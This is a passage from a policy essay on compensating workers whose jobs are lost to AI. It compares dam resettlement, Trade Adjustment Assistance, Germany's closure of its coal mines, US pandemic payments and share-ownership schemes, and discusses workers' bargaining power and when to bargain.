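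Workers may also lose the power that helped earlier generations win better treatment. Trammell and Ho note that democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because industry needed literate workers gathered in cities, where they could also organise and strike. If machines do the work, employers lose that reason to share the gains, and governments could lose a reason too. Mass unemployment would now cost the US government much of its tax revenue, but if AI profits replaced wages as its main source of tax, it could neglect people without jobs and lose little revenue.

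Even before dam construction began, subsistence farmers in the valley usually had little bargaining power because the state needed neither their labour nor their taxes. Today's workers have much more, which is a reason to expect better treatment for them than dam families got, but only while their work remains valuable. Any loss of that bargaining power will be gradual, and nobody will announce when it is gone.

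People who lose from AI may also live in a different country from whoever would compensate them. Most families displaced by dams lived under the government that owed them money. More than 1.5 million Filipinos work in outsourcing, and they can't vote against an American president who ignores them. Lesotho's treaty with South Africa set out the living standard that the highland communities were owed, but no treaty does this for AI. The record of dams is therefore probably too optimistic for workers outside the countries that tax the AI companies.

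### Whether companies can hand down a social contract

AI companies have begun to propose a new social contract before most people have asked for one. Free Systems argues that this cannot work, because people win such contracts by fighting for them. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal while Huey Long, the Townsend pension movement and striking factory workers threatened something more radical. Britain's welfare state followed wartime mobilisation and decades of labour organising. If mass layoffs came, voters would probably reject the companies' offer as too little and demand bans on using AI in some industries or far higher taxes.

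The record of dams mostly supports this view. The Cree got their agreement by going to court while the builders could still lose, and the survivors of Río Negro got negotiations by occupying the dam that had displaced them. The best counterexample is US pandemic relief. In March 2020 the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a relief law that included cash for most households, although no movement had spent years demanding it. Nearly everybody felt at risk, and an election was seven months away. Politicians can evidently grant generous aid on their own initiative in such conditions, but this aid lasted only about a year and a half.

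Free Systems wants the AI companies to focus on measuring job losses. It also suggests laws that, if unemployment reached a set level, would make the companies share profits and compensate workers. Somebody would still have to get such a law passed before most of the losses had happened, which considerably weakens the essay's argument.

It is harder to judge when people should bargain. If they can win a lasting bargain only after they have been hurt and have organised, it makes sense to wait. But if Trammell and Ho's worry is right, waiting weakens them, because workers gain no leverage by striking once machines have replaced them. The dam cases favour bargaining early, since the Cree did far better than the Missouri tribes, who had to lobby after losing their land.

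### Whether owning shares makes people safe

Some people conclude that only ownership settled in advance is safe, because a cash benefit lasts only as long as the state chooses to pay it. Trammell and Ho compare the weakest kind of arrangement to a world in which robot owners give money away because each wants to keep the others' cooperation. Such giving might last for generations, or one shock could end it. Shares pay dividends wherever the company moves, which would matter most to a worker in Manila. American courts also treat shares as property, so the government would have to pay for taking them, whereas Congress can cut Social Security by changing the law.

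Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a state might hand out shares instead of cash that people could use to buy them. Many people would save too little or invest badly. If a few people owned most of the machines, they could gain dangerous political power, so widespread ownership protects everyone. A state may also manage a large holding more cheaply than millions of small investors could.

Two earlier transfers show what this depends on. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many quickly sold them for cash, and a small number of people ended up controlling much of the country's industry. Alaska Native people did better under a settlement that Congress passed in 1971, when oil companies needed Native land claims resolved before they could build a pipeline. They received 44 million acres and $962.5 million through new corporations,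 and the law barred them from selling their shares for twenty years, a ban Congress later extended. Several corporations came close to failing in the 1980s, but the shares stayed with Native families. The settlement also repeated a mistake made with dams by leaving out children born after the law passed, who got no shares unless they inherited them or a corporation later voted to include them.

A government fund would bring back the conflict of interest between owning companies and regulating them. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that if the fund held shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, its managers would promote chip sales as eagerly as private investors do. Its example is Norway, whose fund owns large stakes in oil companies and does not seem to have made them greener. The example is fairly weak, because Norway's fund usually holds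 only one or two per cent of a company and can't outvote the other shareholders, whereas Sanders's fund would own half. The objection also applies much less to shares that individuals hold themselves.

### Trade, coal and the pandemic

Three other programmes resemble the AI case in ways that dam resettlement does not. Trade Adjustment Assistance helped Americans who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Germany closed its hard coal mines under an agreement with the miners' union. The US pandemic payments went to most of the population at once.

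| Programme | Who got help | What they got | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | By 2013, about 2.2 million of the 4.8 million workers certified since 1974 | In recent years, an average of $23,000 in income support and $13,000 in training | Approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years |
| German hard coal, 2007–2018 | Nearly all of about 33,000 employees | Work until closure, a transfer, or early-retirement pay | No compulsory dismissals |
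| US pandemic payments, 2020–2021 | Most households, with about 160 million payments in the first round | Up to $3,200 per adult over three rounds | Poverty fell from about 12% to 8%, then returned to 12% |

The trade programme is the closest match, because it tried to compensate people for an economic change that policymakers expected to benefit the country as a whole. Congress created it in 1962 to win support for lower tariffs. Equitable Growth reports that officials approved none of the first 26 applications in more than six years. Members of Congress had tightened the law's wording, and the commission that applied it read it even more strictly. After Congress loosened the rules, officials approved 81% of claims in 1980, but the rate fell below 15% under President Reagan.

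Equitable Growth also compares the roughly 130,000 workers a year that the programme covered from 2004 to 2006 with as many as 2 million jobs lost to Chinese imports. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the first figure is annual and the second is a total. If those losses were spread over seven years, the programme covered at most 45% of them. Fewer than half of the workers certified since 1974 used it. On that basis, only about one in five of the workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports got any help.

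The help was worthwhile for the workers it reached, although evaluations disagree. A 2012 study for the Labor Department estimated that the programme cost society a net $53,802 per participant, but it followed people for only four years, during a deep recession. The economist Benjamin Hyman used a better method in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2022). Some government investigators approved far more claims than others, and groups of workers were assigned to them almost at random, so he could separate the effect of approval from differences between the workers. His estimate is the $50,000 in the table, which would replace about 40% of the pay lost over ten years by someone whose annual pay had fallen from $50,000 to $37,500.

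The programme's wage insurance also did well. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared workers just above and just below the minimum age of 50. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned about $18,000 more over four years, and the insurance paid for itself.

Congress still let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse on 1 July 2022. Workers who had been certified but not yet laid off lost their right to help, including 1,925 at Electrolux in Tennessee. By March 2025 another 192,296 workers were waiting on petitions that officials could no longer investigate, according to the Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025). A March 2026 draft bill from the office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, the *TAA Modernization Act* (2026), would restore the programme.

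The German miners were in a much stronger position. A 1951 law gave their union half the seats on the mining companies' supervisory boards. In 2007 the union agreed with the government and the company to end subsidised mining by 2018, on condition that nobody was dismissed. Miners moved to other pits or jobs, and those who had worked underground could leave at 50 with state support until their pensions began. The last pit closed in December 2018. A foundation now uses income from its shares in the chemicals company Evonik to pay for permanent damage from the mines, which will always need water pumped out of them. But young people who would once have become miners got nothing from the deal, and parts of the Ruhr still have some of the highest unemployment in Germany.

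The pandemic payments reached people fastest. The first deposits arrived about two weeks after the law passed, because the tax authorities already had most people's bank details and did not ask whether the virus had harmed them. But around 9 million people who did not normally file tax returns had to claim their payments separately, and some never did. Congress also extended unemployment benefits to freelancers and added a flat $600 a week, since many states' computers could not calculate a percentage of each person's wage. More than half of the people receiving unemployment benefits got more than they had earned at work. Congress's auditors later estimated that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion of the unemployment money.

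The successes share several features with the better dam cases. Officials worked from an existing list, such as a payroll or tax file, and did not investigate why each person had lost income. Recipients had power when the terms were set, through a union, a court case or an election. The German miners also had money committed for all eleven years, whereas Congress could let the American workers' programme expire. Where incomes lasted, as at Shuikou in China, people got new work or land as well as cash. The pandemic payments had only the first two features, so they relieved poverty without leaving people better able to earn a living.

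Copying Germany's arrangement for coal miners would be affordable for AI but slow. In 2007, Germany was spending roughly €2 billion a year on coal subsidies, or about €60,000 per employee. Supporting 10 million Americans at a similar rate would cost around $650 billion a year, about 2% of US output. But the miners had eleven years' notice. If 3% of a workforce retires each year, retirement alone shrinks it by 28% over eleven years but only 9% over three.
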